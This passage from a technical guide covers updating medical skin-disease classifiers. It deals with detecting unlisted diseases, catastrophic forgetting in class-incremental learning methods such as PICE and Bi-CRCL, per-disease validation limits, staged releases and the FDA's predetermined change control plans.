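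The service can improve these odds by auditing the most dangerous labels more heavily. In the earlier harm estimate, which assumed no detector, 50 patients a year had pyoderma gangrenosum and 30 got the label "infected wound". If 2,000 patients a year get that label, an audit of 200 of them has about a 95% chance of including at least one with pyoderma gangrenosum. A random audit of all patients would need to include about 6,000 for the same chance. But a targeted audit finds only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for, so the service still needs a smaller random audit.

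### From suspicious cases to a new class

Suppose the skin service has identified 40 patients whom the classifier labelled as having eczema but whose rash got worse on steroid cream. It found them through flags, overrides, audits and return visits. Using only flags would miss the patients whom the classifier misdiagnosed most confidently.

The team first groups cases that resemble each other. Software can do this by comparing image features, preferably from a network other than the classifier, because the classifier's features may lack the detail that distinguishes the new disease. The team should also compare body site, age, travel, test results and treatment response, since two diseases can look alike in photographs. Researchers have found new tumour types by clustering brain tumours that matched no existing class. A cluster only suggests a new disease, because the software will also group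 images that share a camera or a background.

| Possible explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A new camera, lens or scanner | Patients with confirmed listed diseases also look unusual on the new equipment |
| An unusual form of a listed disease | Independent tests confirm the listed disease |
| A known disease missing from the list | An established test confirms it |
| Several diseases that look alike | Tests or treatment responses divide the group |
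| A disease that nobody has defined | Tests for known diseases are negative, and the patients share a finding that comparison patients lack |

Equipment is worth checking early because the check takes little effort. In a routine audit, Thomas and colleagues found that staff had taken a small number of photographs with an unapproved magnifying lens. The team can retake some photographs with the old equipment, or compare patients with listed diseases before and after the equipment changed. If all the suspicious cases come from one clinic, the cause could be either the equipment there or a local outbreak.

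*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents software that automates part of this check. The software estimates the new disease mix from the classifier's outputs, resamples older cases to match it, and compares the image features again. If the difference disappears, a change in the mix explains it; otherwise, the images themselves have changed. Using features matters for this step because, with 250 mammography exams, monitoring the classifier's outputs detected only 25% of scanner changes, while monitoring features from trained networks detected at least 80%.

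The method assumes that every patient has a disease on the list. A new disease would probably leave a difference after the adjustment, and the software would report it as a change in image conditions. A hospital that accepted this result without checking it might recalibrate its scanner while patients with the new disease kept arriving.

Next, specialists examine the suspicious cases mixed with confirmed cases of eczema, without seeing the classifier's label or the computer's grouping. If they can't tell the two groups apart, the disease may still be distinct, but the evidence has to come from something other than the photographs. For tinea, that could be a skin scraping examined for fungus. The test should be independent of whatever misled the classifier. Microscopy of the infant brain tissue did not meet this requirement. Response to treatment is useful supporting evidence, though some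 diseases improve without treatment and several may respond to the same drug.

A single hospital may never collect enough cases. If a disease affects 1 patient in 5,000, a service with 100,000 cases a year sees about 20 patients with it and would take five years to reach the 100 cases that Google required for a listed condition. Ten such services could reach 100 in six months by pooling their cases. Pooling also helps to distinguish signs of the disease from differences caused by equipment, provided each hospital also contributes ordinary eczema cases.

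Before anyone trains the classifier on the new class, the hospitals need a written definition of which findings and tests qualify a patient and which exclude one. Two specialists should be able to apply it separately and mostly agree. The definition should also specify how to handle patients who meet it only partly, and whether the new disease needs different treatment from related diseases on the list. If it doesn't, a broader existing class may be enough. The team then applies the definition to stored cases, since some of the old "eczema" training images may show the new disease.

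### Protecting patients before an update

The hospital can act before a new disease class is confirmed. If a wrong label could lead to a patient losing a limb, a few credible cases justify a temporary safeguard, alongside any report the law requires.

Warning clinicians is the quickest measure. A warning that the classifier doesn't recognise tinea and may label it eczema is more useful than a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. But some pathologists in the larynx study followed wrong predictions despite a low-confidence warning, so a warning alone is weak protection against a serious error.

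A rule for the affected patients, such as the earlier requirement for a dermatologist's opinion before surgery if the patient is stable enough to wait, depends less on memory. The harm estimate can show whether such a rule would do more good than harm. In that example, patients lost 540 days of full health a year because pyoderma gangrenosum was mistaken for an infected wound. If a dermatologist reviewed all 2,000 patients labelled "infected wound" and prevented every wrong treatment, the rule would do more good than harm as long as the patients lost less than 0.27 days of full health each, on average, to the delay, or about six and a half hours.

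The hospital can also narrow the classifier's use. DERM's intended use already excludes rashes, infectious diseases, open ulcers and patients under 18, all of which would bring in conditions it has no label for. This works only if staff can recognise the excluded patients beforehand. A clinic can exclude children or ulcers, but it can't exclude patients with tinea when the classifier is supposed to help diagnose the rash.

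NICE's guidance on DERM combines several of these measures. It allows NHS services to use the program for three years while the company collects evidence. NICE also asks for regular monitoring and for a healthcare professional to review cases from people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NICE may revise or withdraw the guidance if the company doesn't produce the evidence. It updated the evidence requirements in March 2026 but left the recommendations unchanged.

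Taking the classifier out of use is appropriate when the error is dangerous and the hospital can't identify or protect the patients at risk. Kore and colleagues list this as a possible response to a detected shift. Withdrawal removes any benefit the classifier brought, such as shorter waits or finding cancers that a doctor alone would have missed, so the hospital needs enough staff to take over its work.

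None of these measures helps patients who have already received the wrong label, so the hospital should search its records for earlier patients with the same label and similar findings. It should start with those whose treatment could still be harming them. For tinea, that means patients still using a steroid cream for "eczema" that hasn't improved.

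## Adding a disease class without losing the old ones

Once specialists have confirmed a new disease and agreed on a definition, developers can train the classifier to recognise it. Suppose the skin service now has 100 confirmed cases of tinea. It needs a classifier that recognises tinea as well as all the earlier diseases. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the developers still have the old training cases.

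### Retraining on all the data

The simplest choice, and usually the most accurate, is to combine the old and new cases and train again. The network then trains on eczema alongside tinea and can learn what separates them. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, compared training on all the data with 15 methods that learn classes in stages, using 100 categories of everyday pictures. The network trained on all the data got about 70% of the test images right. The best staged method got 50% right when the categories arrived in five groups and 42% when they arrived in twenty.

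Retraining also lets the team relabel any stored eczema images that really show tinea, which it can't do once the images are gone.

The computing time needed to retrain on a few thousand images is rarely a good reason to avoid it, though it can be for very large collections or networks. A more common obstacle is not having the old images. A hospital that bought its classifier may never have had the manufacturer's training data, and a data-sharing agreement may have required the developer to delete the images after the first version. *Class Incremental Medical Image Segmentation via Prototype-Guided Calibration and Dual-Aligned Distillation* (2025) attributes the lack of access to privacy, storage and legal limits, and describes it as common in clinical imaging. Research on staged learning generally assumes that the old images are gone, so a team should check whether that is true in its own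 case before accepting the loss of accuracy. A developer that keeps its reference cases can retrain in full for each version, as with the Heidelberg brain tumour classifier.

### Learning classes in stages

*Class-incremental learning* means training a model on new classes in stages, after which it must choose among all classes learned so far. At stage t, developers have a training set D_t, and its cases belong to a set of new classes C_t. No class appears in more than one stage. After stage t, the model must choose from the combined list

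Y_t = C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ C_t

For the skin service, C₁ might be eczema, psoriasis and acne, and C₂ tinea. In the strictest version, developers can use only D_t at stage t, and the model isn't given the stage that a patient's disease belongs to. Some experiments supply that information, which makes the task much easier, but a clinic can't supply it without already knowing part of the diagnosis.

Researchers usually measure catastrophic forgetting as the model's best past accuracy on an earlier group of classes minus its current accuracy on that group.

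### How new cases push out old ones

To see how forgetting happens, suppose a network has two features, scaling and a ring-shaped border, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. Eczema patients have only scaling, and tinea patients have both. The old classifier gives eczema a weight of 4 for scaling and 0 for the border. Developers add a tinea class with both weights at 0, so a tinea patient scores 4 for eczema and 0 for tinea.

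For each training case, the standard training step changes every disease's weights as follows:

change in weight = step size × (target − share) × feature

The target is 1 for the correct disease and 0 for the others, so a tinea case raises the tinea weights and lowers the eczema weights by the same amount. This applies to both features because the patient has both. The table shows what happens if developers train only on tinea cases.

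| Total change in each weight | Tinea patient's scores (eczema, tinea) | Share for tinea | Eczema patient's scores (eczema, tinea) | Share for eczema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 0.02 | 4, 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2, 2 | 0.50 | 3, 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0, 4 | 0.98 | 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | −1, 5 | 0.998 | 1.5, 2.5 | 0.27 |

By the last row, the classifier labels a typical eczema patient "tinea". The training penalty fell the whole time because there were no eczema cases to raise it. Mixing in eczema cases would have pushed the scaling weights back and left the border to separate the two diseases. For example, eczema weights of 4 and 0 with tinea weights of 0 and 8 give both patients the right diagnosis, each with a share of 0.98.

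In a real network, training also changes the earlier layers, so features that the old diseases depend on can disappear. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-CRCL*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy on images of eight skin diseases, introduced two at a time. A network trained on each pair in turn, with no protection against forgetting, ended with 18% accuracy over all eight, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same network trained on all the images at once got 68%.

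Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Class-incremental learning* (2020) points out that accuracy on old classes also drops because the model has more classes to choose from. Some eczema looks like tinea, so even a fully retrained classifier will misdiagnose a few patients whom the old one got right. The best comparison for a staged update is therefore a fully retrained classifier with the same list of diseases, if the developers can build one.

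### When a forgotten disease becomes unseen again

If an update makes the classifier forget a rare disease, the classifier gives patients with that disease some other label from its list, possibly with high confidence. It makes the same error with diseases that were never on the list.

Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Novelty Detection*, tested whether a detector can tell forgotten images, which a network once classified correctly but now gets wrong, from images in categories it has not yet learned. They trained networks on 200 categories of photographs in ten stages and made this comparison after each stage. In one version, the network kept 25 old images per category to train on again. Near the end of the sequence, the best possible threshold on softmax confidence still confused forgotten and never-learned images 46.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.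 It separated forgotten from remembered images somewhat better, with an error of 30.6%. Forgotten and never-learned images were much easier to tell apart when each stage used a completely different kind of picture, such as flowers and then cars, but a new skin disease usually resembles the old ones.

A detector may therefore flag some patients with a forgotten disease. These patients are worse off in one respect than patients with an unseen disease, because the product's documentation still lists their disease and clinicians will assume that the classifier can recognise it. The hospital will also count those flags as false alarms and may change the threshold to get rid of them.

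### Penalties, distillation and replay

One way to limit forgetting is to add a training penalty for changing weights that the old diseases depend on:

total penalty = α × penalty on new cases + (1 − α) × Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

The sum runs over all the weights, and α sets the balance between learning the new disease and retaining the old ones. In the tinea example, a high importance for eczema's scaling weight would keep it near 4. This method needs no old images, but training still never compares an eczema patient with a tinea patient. The results are often poor. In *STAIL*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the best-known penalty of this kind on ultrasound images in 41 categories. The classifier's final AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, and its AUROC on earlier groups had fallen by an average of 0.38.

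*Distillation* uses a saved copy of the old classifier. Developers run the new images through it and penalise the updated classifier when its outputs for the old classes differ from the copy's. This protects the old behaviour on images that resemble the new cases, so it may do little for acne if all the new cases are tinea. In the tests by Gupta and colleagues, the best-known version averaged about 45% accuracy over the stages, compared with 76% for retraining on everything.

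*Replay* means mixing stored old cases into the training on new classes. It directly addresses the problem in the example because the stored eczema cases counteract the effect of training on the tinea cases. Methods that kept old images performed best as a group in the same comparison, although they stored only 2,000 of the 50,000 training images.

The choice of images to store matters most for rare diseases. Suppose a hospital may keep 500 of its 10,000 old images, and 40 of the 10,000 show a dangerous rare disease. A random selection would include about two of those 40. Keeping all 40 would use less than a tenth of the space. The network may then memorise them, so the team also needs images from other patients with the disease to test it.

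Replay requires the hospital to keep patient images, and it can still perform poorly. In *PICE*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested two replay methods on the same eight skin diseases. With 500 stored images, both ended at about 44% accuracy, well below several methods that stored none.

### Adapters on a frozen network

Most of those stronger methods start with a network that has already learned from millions of everyday photographs. Developers freeze its weights and insert small trainable layers called *adapters*. An adapter compresses a layer's input x to a shorter list of numbers, replaces the negative ones with zero, expands the list again and adds the result to the layer's normal output:

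output = frozen layer's output + ReLU(x × W_down) × W_up

In the network that Zhu and colleagues used, a full set of adapters has about 1.2 million weights, and the frozen part has about 86 million. Developers can train a new set for each group of diseases and leave the earlier sets unchanged, which preserves the features used to recognize the old diseases.

The software then has to decide which adapters to use for a patient whose disease is unknown. *Open-World Continual Learning* (2023) splits the problem into two factors, much like the earlier identity for listed and unlisted diseases:

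P(eczema given x) = P(eczema given x, disease is in group 1) × P(disease is in group 1 given x)

The paper proves that staged learning can succeed only if both factors are good, and that estimating the second is a form of out-of-distribution detection between the learned groups. A method can do this well and still fail on a disease outside all the groups, so the paper calls the usual research setting "closed-world".

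### PICE and its synthetic cases

Zhu and colleagues designed PICE for developers who can't keep any old images. For each disease, it stores the average of the features and their covariance, the measure of spread that the Mahalanobis distance also uses. The network produces 768 features, so PICE stores about 590,000 numbers per disease (768 + 768 × 768), however many patients there were.

When a new group of diseases arrives, PICE tests whether it needs new adapters. For each earlier group, it uses the stored averages and covariances to draw synthetic features, assuming the features follow a bell curve. It then runs the new images through that group's adapters and trains a simple classifier to tell the real new features from the synthetic old ones. If the classifier can't separate them well, PICE reuses the adapters of the closest group; otherwise, it trains new adapters in the last four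 layers. All groups share one set of adapters in the earlier layers.

This test can fail when diseases look alike. If tinea produces nearly the same features as eczema, PICE will tend to reuse the eczema adapters, but those may discard the ring-shaped border that the classifier needs to tell the two apart. On the skin images, reuse helped on average. PICE added adapters for two of the three new groups and reused them for the other. Its accuracy, averaged over all stages, was 78.0%, compared with 76.8% when every group got new adapters and 75.8% when none did. Zhu and colleagues report only averages, which can't rule out harm to a single disease.

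PICE then retrains the final layer on equal numbers of synthetic cases from every disease, old and new. This works like replay, with synthetic features in place of patient images. After this step, the share of old-disease test images that the classifier mislabelled as a new disease fell from 27.7% to 13.1%.

The synthetic cases are only as good as the stored summary. If tinea looks very different on the scalp and on the foot, the centre of a single bell curve will fall between the two, where there may be no real patients. If the stored eczema average included some mislabelled tinea cases, nobody can remove them later.

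The skin test used 3,555 training images and 705 test images from the same contest series as the earlier skin experiments. After the first update, PICE was 79.7% accurate on the two old diseases and 81.2% accurate on the two new ones. After the third and final update, it was 64.3% accurate on the six older diseases and 73.3% accurate on the newest two. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for old diseases, 71.10%, which is probably an average over the three updates. The abstract also reports a 7.60% improvement on new diseases over the best earlier method. This is probably a relative gain, because the paper describes a rise in average accuracy from 75.04% to 77.98% as 3.92%.

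PICE's final accuracy over all eight diseases was 66.6%, compared with 61.2% for the best competitor. Some competitors did slightly better than PICE on the newest pair of diseases but had largely lost the ability to recognize the other six. One got 75.6% on the newest pair and 18.9% on the older six. A team that tested only the diseases it had just added would have preferred that method to PICE.

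The order in which diseases arrive also affects the result, and a hospital can't choose it. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried all 90 ways of teaching a network six everyday categories in three stages. For one method, the gap between the easiest and hardest orders reached 20%. Researchers usually average results over three to five random orders, so they are likely to miss the worst ones. When Zhu and colleagues tried a deliberately hard order, PICE's final accuracy fell from 66.6% to 61.1%.

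### Bi-CRCL and STAIL

Bi-CRCL also works without old images, but it keeps two sets of adapters that change at different speeds. For each new group of diseases, the fast set starts as a copy of the slow set and trains on the new cases. The slow set then moves a small step towards it:

slow weights = 0.99 × old slow weights + 0.01 × fast weights

To make a diagnosis, the software compares the two sets' answers. If they are similar, it uses the one with the higher confidence. Otherwise, it combines them.

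The final layer uses ridge regression, which has an exact solution based on running totals of the features and labels. Developers can add the new cases to these totals without reopening the old images, and the result matches retraining that layer on all the cases. The match is exact only while the features stay the same. Bi-CRCL's adapters keep changing, so the old totals gradually go out of date.

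The table shows the final accuracy that Wu and colleagues report on five collections of medical images.

| Images | All data at once | Staged, no protection | Bi-CRCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel tissue | 99.98% | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Blood cells | 99.6% | 14.5% | 97.6% |
| Chest scans, including COVID-19 | 92.4% | 10.5% | 88.2% |
| Mixture of four collections | 73.6% | 5.7% | 69.7% |
| Skin diseases | 67.7% | 17.9% | 62.0% |

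Bi-CRCL avoided most of the forgetting. It lost the least accuracy on bowel tissue and blood cells, which were easy to classify anyway, and the most on skin. PICE did better on the same skin images, with 66.6%. The two papers' tests are probably comparable, because both report nearly the same final accuracy for an earlier version of Bi-CRCL (61.2% and 61.3%). Part of PICE's lead could be due to chance, since there were only 705 test images.

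Wu and colleagues also found that adding a store of old images to Bi-CRCL made no difference on skin images and lowered accuracy on chest scans by two percentage points. In their tests, networks pretrained on medical images did worse than the one pretrained on everyday photographs. Bi-CRCL's accuracy on skin images was 62% with the network trained on everyday photographs, 54% with one trained on biomedical images and captions, and 33% with one trained on chest X-rays.

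STAIL keeps a few old images and many more old text reports. A language model turns each report into a list of numbers, and training pulls each image's features towards the numbers for its report. The language model's weights are fixed, so these numbers remain stable reference points while the image network learns new diseases.

The benefit varied widely by image type. When Gao and colleagues added STAIL to plain replay on the ultrasound images, the final AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.79, and the average loss on earlier groups fell from 0.17 to 0.06. On retinal photographs and chest X-rays, the final AUROC rose by less than 0.01, which is smaller than the variation between runs. When STAIL was added to other methods, the best result on chest X-rays was only 0.61. A simpler version that only pulled each image towards its own report reached 0.85 on ultrasound, so the full method isn't always the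 best choice.

Replacing images with reports saves storage but doesn't remove the privacy problem, because a report can contain a patient's name, age and history. Even PICE's averages carry some privacy risk, because an average over two or three patients with a rare disease is close to their individual data.

### Adding examples instead of training

Narayanan and colleagues add new classes without training on them. Their model predicts the label of each new image by comparing it with a set of labelled examples. To add a class, the team adds examples of it to the set. The weights stay frozen, so new classes can't overwrite them.

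They tested this on handwritten digits that arrived two at a time, with five stored examples of each. The model had previously trained only on letters. Its final accuracy was 79%, compared with 75% for a replay method that trained on all the new images at each step.

The model could still become less accurate on old classes. In one run, accuracy on the digits 2 and 3 fell from 80% to 56% after 6 and 7 were added. Of the 108 images that went from right to wrong, 92 were 2s that the model now called 7s. The model's internal description of those images had barely changed, but the new examples of 7 resembled them. In the same way, adding a disease that looks like one already listed could lead the model to mistake the listed disease for the new one.

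In the medical experiment, the model had to decide from chest X-rays whether a patient had tuberculosis. The X-rays came from four hospitals, with 16 stored examples per class from each. The model received data from one hospital after another, but the two classes stayed the same, so the experiment tested whether it could adapt to new hospitals. The only evidence that this method can add a class comes from digits.

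With this design, a hospital that is allowed to store patient images can correct or delete an example immediately if its diagnosis turns out to be wrong. But the model gives a probability of exactly zero to any class with no stored examples, so it remains a closed-set classifier.

### Diseases that remain unseen after the update

The tests of PICE, Bi-CRCL, STAIL and the example-based method after each update cover only the classes learned so far, so none measures what happens to patients with a disease still missing from the list.

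Such tests don't measure how a classifier handles a disease before learning it, as the skin experiment with PICE shows. The classifier starts with moles and dermatofibroma, a harmless skin lump, and learns melanoma only in the last update. At the start, it would have to label every melanoma as one of these two harmless conditions. Zhu and colleagues had the melanoma test images throughout, so they could have measured the classifier's confidence in those labels. They acknowledge that PICE can't identify unseen diseases and needs someone to define each new class beforehand.

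A hospital therefore can't assume that its detector will still work after an update, and experiments on everyday pictures suggest that it may not. Aljundi and colleagues found that detection of never-learned categories got worse as the stages went on, even when they compared those images only with ones the network still classified correctly. Gupta and colleagues also tested detectors on categories the network had not been taught yet, and found that simple scores based on the classifier's outputs, such as softmax confidence and energy, were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance did much worse with almost every staged method, probably because training had changed the features but the stored averages had not been updated. Combining the most accurate staged method with the best detector did not always give the best detection, so a team has to test the two together.

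PICE might avoid part of this problem, because it keeps old adapters frozen and its stored averages should stay valid. It also measures how similar each patient is to the stored diseases, but it uses these similarities only to choose and weight adapters. A softmax step makes the weights add up to 1 even when the patient resembles none of the diseases. Developers could use low similarity to every stored disease to flag patients who may have a disease missing from the training data, but they would have to test how well that works.

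The missing test is easy to add. The team keeps a few diseases out of every stage and measures their detection rate before and after the update. Because an update can shift all the scores, the team should reset the threshold each time to keep the false-alarm rate the same. Flagging a tinea patient, which was correct before the update, counts as a false alarm afterwards.

### How an average hides a lost disease

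Suppose the skin service adds tinea to its classifier and then tests it on 1,000 patients with diseases it already covered. One of these diseases is cutaneous lymphoma, a rare cancer that can look like eczema.

| Disease | Test cases | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eczema | 500 | 400 (80%) | 410 (82%) |
| Acne | 300 | 270 (90%) | 273 (91%) |
| Psoriasis | 180 | 135 (75%) | 135 (75%) |
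| Cutaneous lymphoma | 20 | 14 (70%) | 2 (10%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 819 (81.9%) | 820 (82.0%) |

Overall accuracy rises slightly, even though the classifier loses almost all its ability to recognise the lymphoma. It gets 13 more eczema and acne patients right and 12 more lymphoma patients wrong. This is a bad trade because a patient whose cancer is treated as eczema is harmed far more than a patient whose acne is mislabelled.

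When each disease has equal weight, the problem is visible because the average falls from 79% to 65%. With 26 diseases, the same collapse would lower the average by only 2.3 percentage points, which a team could easily mistake for ordinary variation. A group's accuracy can also hide a loss in one disease. Zhu and colleagues report old and new accuracy for groups of two or more diseases, so their figures don't show whether accuracy was much worse for one disease in a group than for another. The acceptance tests for an update therefore need a separate minimum for each dangerous disease.

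### Learning from a handful of cases

If a hospital has only five confirmed cases of a new disease, the average of their features is a rough estimate of the average across all patients with the disease. The estimate's typical error is the spread between patients divided by the square root of the number of cases, or about 45% of the spread with five cases and 10% with 100.

The covariance is a bigger problem, because five cases can show variation in at most four independent directions and PICE's network has 768 features. PICE adds a small constant to every feature's variance so that the calculation still works, but this constant doesn't measure how patients differ. The synthetic cases will probably vary less than real patients, so the final layer may learn too narrow a range for the disease. Developers could use the covariance of a related disease with more cases, if it is reasonable to assume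 that the two vary similarly. Wu and colleagues also warn that Bi-CRCL may do worse when a new class has few cases.

Methods that compare a patient with stored examples don't need to estimate a covariance, and five examples per class were enough for fairly good results on digits. But digits vary far less than rashes, and the digit images were all effectively taken under the same conditions. Five rash photographs from one clinic could all share the same camera and lighting.

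Testing the new class is just as difficult. If the classifier gets all five test patients right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still runs from 48% to 100%. With ten patients, the team can train on nine, test on the tenth and repeat until each patient has been tested once. This uses the cases efficiently, but ten patients can't show how the disease looks in other patients.

A class built from so few cases can still usefully prompt a further test. If the classifier gives tinea a share of even 0.1, the software could suggest a skin scraping before the doctor prescribes a steroid. For a dangerous disease with no quick test, it could suggest a referral to a specialist. The classifier doesn't have to be right about the diagnosis, as long as the number of extra tests stays manageable.

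### Models that can name diseases outside a fixed list

General vision-language models might make some of these updates unnecessary, because they can name diseases that no developer listed as a class. For example, if a model learned about tinea in pretraining, nobody has to add a class for it.

The 2026 results from *SkinFlow* and *Diagnosis by Composition*, discussed earlier, are encouraging for diseases that someone can already describe. Such models could help most with rare diseases that have a good textbook description but few images.

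A model that can write a disease's name may still fail to recognise the disease. For example, a model that has the word "tinea" in its vocabulary may label most tinea cases as eczema if its image features don't separate the two. If a disease emerged after the model was trained, its name isn't in the vocabulary, so the model will probably answer with a familiar disease until someone supplies a description or examples. Training the model further on new cases can also make it forget diseases it learned earlier, for the same reason as in the tinea example.

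An open vocabulary also makes testing harder. After an update to a closed-set classifier with 27 classes, the hospital can check its accuracy on each one. A model that can name thousands of diseases has no such fixed list, so the hospital has to choose which diseases to test. It can start with the diseases its patients commonly have and add the dangerous look-alikes from its harm estimate. If the supplier updates the model, the hospital should retest every disease on its list, because a version that is better overall may still be worse at one of them.

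## Validating and authorising the updated classifier

A hospital should accept an updated classifier only if it passes tests whose pass marks the team wrote down before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, a team that finds the new version worse at one disease can easily think of a reason to ignore that result. Suppose the skin service has added tinea to its classifier and must decide whether to use the new version on patients.

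### A locked test set

A *locked* test set contains cases that nobody uses to train the classifier, choose between versions or set thresholds. The set is safest with someone outside the development team. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers planned updates to AI devices, recommends that test cases generally come from several sites that did not supply training cases.

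A locked test set becomes less useful each time developers use it. If they test ten versions and keep the one with the best score, part of that score is luck. They can reduce this problem by adding recent cases before each update and keeping some in reserve.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tests a real update on a locked set. The updated program, Fibresolve, reads chest CT scans to help doctors tell idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from more than 200 other lung diseases. Its second version also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The team, which included staff of the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients from two US centres. This made the comparison more precise, because differences between patients could not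 favour either version. A new set of patients would have been stronger evidence, because these 300 had also supplied the main test of the first version and the developers already knew how it had scored on them.

### A limit for each disease

Each listed disease needs its own limit on lost accuracy, and dangerous diseases need stricter limits. The team runs both versions on the same n patients with a disease. It counts the patients whom only the new version diagnoses correctly (gained) and those whom only the old version does (lost):

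change in accuracy = (gained − lost) / n

standard error ≈ √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

Suppose that, of 500 eczema patients, the new version correctly diagnoses 30 that the old version got wrong, and misdiagnoses 20 that the old version got right. Accuracy on these patients rises by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. The one-sided 95% lower limit is 2 − 1.645 × 1.4, or −0.3, so the test rules out a loss of more than 0.3 points at the 95% confidence level.

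The test set has only 20 patients with cutaneous lymphoma. If the new version correctly classifies one patient the old version got wrong, and misclassifies one it got right, accuracy stays the same, but the lower confidence limit for the change is roughly −12 points. The service therefore can't show that accuracy has dropped by no more than the five points allowed, however good the result looks. It can add lymphoma cases from other hospitals, or it can have a dermatologist keep checking the labels that lymphoma patients tend to get.

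The validation had to show that Fibresolve's second version was no more than 10 percentage points less sensitive than the first. The second version found 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for the first. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the second version passed. The limit was generous, because a drop from the first version's 41% sensitivity to 31% would mean finding about a quarter fewer patients.

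Small losses can also add up when each version is compared only with the one before. Three updates that each lose 8 percentage points would lower sensitivity from 41% to 17%. The FDA recommends also comparing each new version with the original, which prevents this.

### What 30 cases of the new disease can prove

If the service trains on 70 of its 100 confirmed tinea cases, it has 30 left for testing. If the classifier's true sensitivity is s, the chance that it gets all 30 right is s³⁰, which is about 5% when s is 0.905. A perfect result therefore supports only a sensitivity of at least about 90%, and the classifier could still be missing one tinea patient in ten. The table shows the same one-sided 95% limit for other numbers of cases.

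| Test cases | Sensitivity is at least, if all are right | Sensitivity is at least, if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 30 | 90% | 85% |
| 59 | 95% | 92% |
| 100 | 97% | 95% |

These limits apply only to patients like the ones in the test. If all 30 attended one clinic, the result could depend on that clinic's camera or on the forms of tinea common in the area. Thirty cases from five other hospitals would be much better evidence, even though the limits would be calculated the same way.

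The team also has to count how often the new version labels other diseases as tinea, which a test on tinea patients alone would not reveal. If the service sees 20,000 eczema patients a year and the classifier mislabels 2% of them as tinea, that is 400 people a year.

### Diseases still missing, and new thresholds

Pyoderma gangrenosum is still missing from the list after the update. The team therefore resets the flagging thresholds, using cases from outside the locked set, and repeats the test on withheld diseases. Tinea can no longer serve as a withheld disease, so the team needs another look-alike.

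If the detection rate for a dangerous disease falls below the agreed minimum, the update fails, even if the classifier recognises tinea perfectly. The team could still release it if they add a direct safeguard for that disease, such as a dermatologist's opinion before surgery.

### A silent run, a staged release and a way back

In a silent run, the new version analyses real patients alongside the old one, but clinicians see only the old version's answers. This can reveal practical faults that a stored test set misses, such as one clinic's software cropping photographs differently. Specialists then review the patients the versions disagree on. Fibresolve's two versions disagreed on about 3% of patients. At that rate, the skin service would have about 12 disagreements to review each working day.

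A silent run of 20 working days would cover 8,000 patients. About 160 of them would have tinea, but only four would have pyoderma gangrenosum, so the run can't replace the test on withheld diseases. It can't show how clinicians will react to the new labels either. The specialists should also review a random sample of patients on whom the versions agree, because both versions may be wrong.

The service can release the update in stages. It might start with one clinic where every patient labelled "tinea" has a skin scraping, and expand only if the scrapings confirm enough of the labels. The team should decide beforehand which results would stop the release and who has the authority to stop it.

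The hospital can go back to the old version only if the old version's software, thresholds and instructions are kept ready to use. Each patient's record should show which version produced the result, so that the hospital can find everyone affected by a fault. Clinicians also need to know that the old version can't recognise tinea, or they may take the absence of tinea from its results as evidence against the disease.

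Fibresolve still uses its first version for patients whose lung capacity is unknown, who made up 29 of the 300 in the study. Only eight of them had the disease, and the program found five. The 95% interval for its sensitivity in this group runs from 31% to 86%, so the study gives little evidence of how well the first version works for these patients.

### Whether to re-examine past patients

Once the classifier can recognise tinea, the service can run it on stored photographs of patients who received another label. In the earlier harm estimate, the old version labelled 1,200 tinea patients a year as having eczema. Suppose it gave that label to 20,000 patients in total. If the new version finds 90% of the tinea patients among them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, it will flag about 1,460 people, of whom 1,080 have tinea. The real result would probably be worse, because these are the patients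 whose tinea looked most like eczema.

Most of the patients on the list will have recovered or received the right diagnosis by then. The service could first ask them whether they still have the rash, and offer a skin scraping only to those who do. The new label alone shouldn't change anyone's treatment, because nobody has tested the classifier on these patients.

Rechecking past cases is more worthwhile when a correct diagnosis would still change the patient's care. For example, if the service adds pyoderma gangrenosum to the classifier and finds a past patient who had it, it can't undo a needless operation, but it can warn the patient's next surgeon that injuring the skin may cause another ulcer. For a short illness with no lasting risk, contacting thousands of people would mostly cause worry.

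The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether they will rerun stored patient data after an update and tell patients and users about clinically meaningful differences, but it does not require them to do either. Manufacturers often don't have patients' contact details, so the hospital and the manufacturer should agree beforehand who will search, who will review the results and who will contact patients.

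### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

A new version that passes these tests may still need regulatory authorisation before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, a manufacturer usually needs a new FDA application for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Changes described in a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) are an exception. The manufacturer includes the plan in its application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

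Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, issued it again on 18 August 2025. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps the same three parts:

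- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must reach. The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the pass marks. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and leave the change out.
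- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

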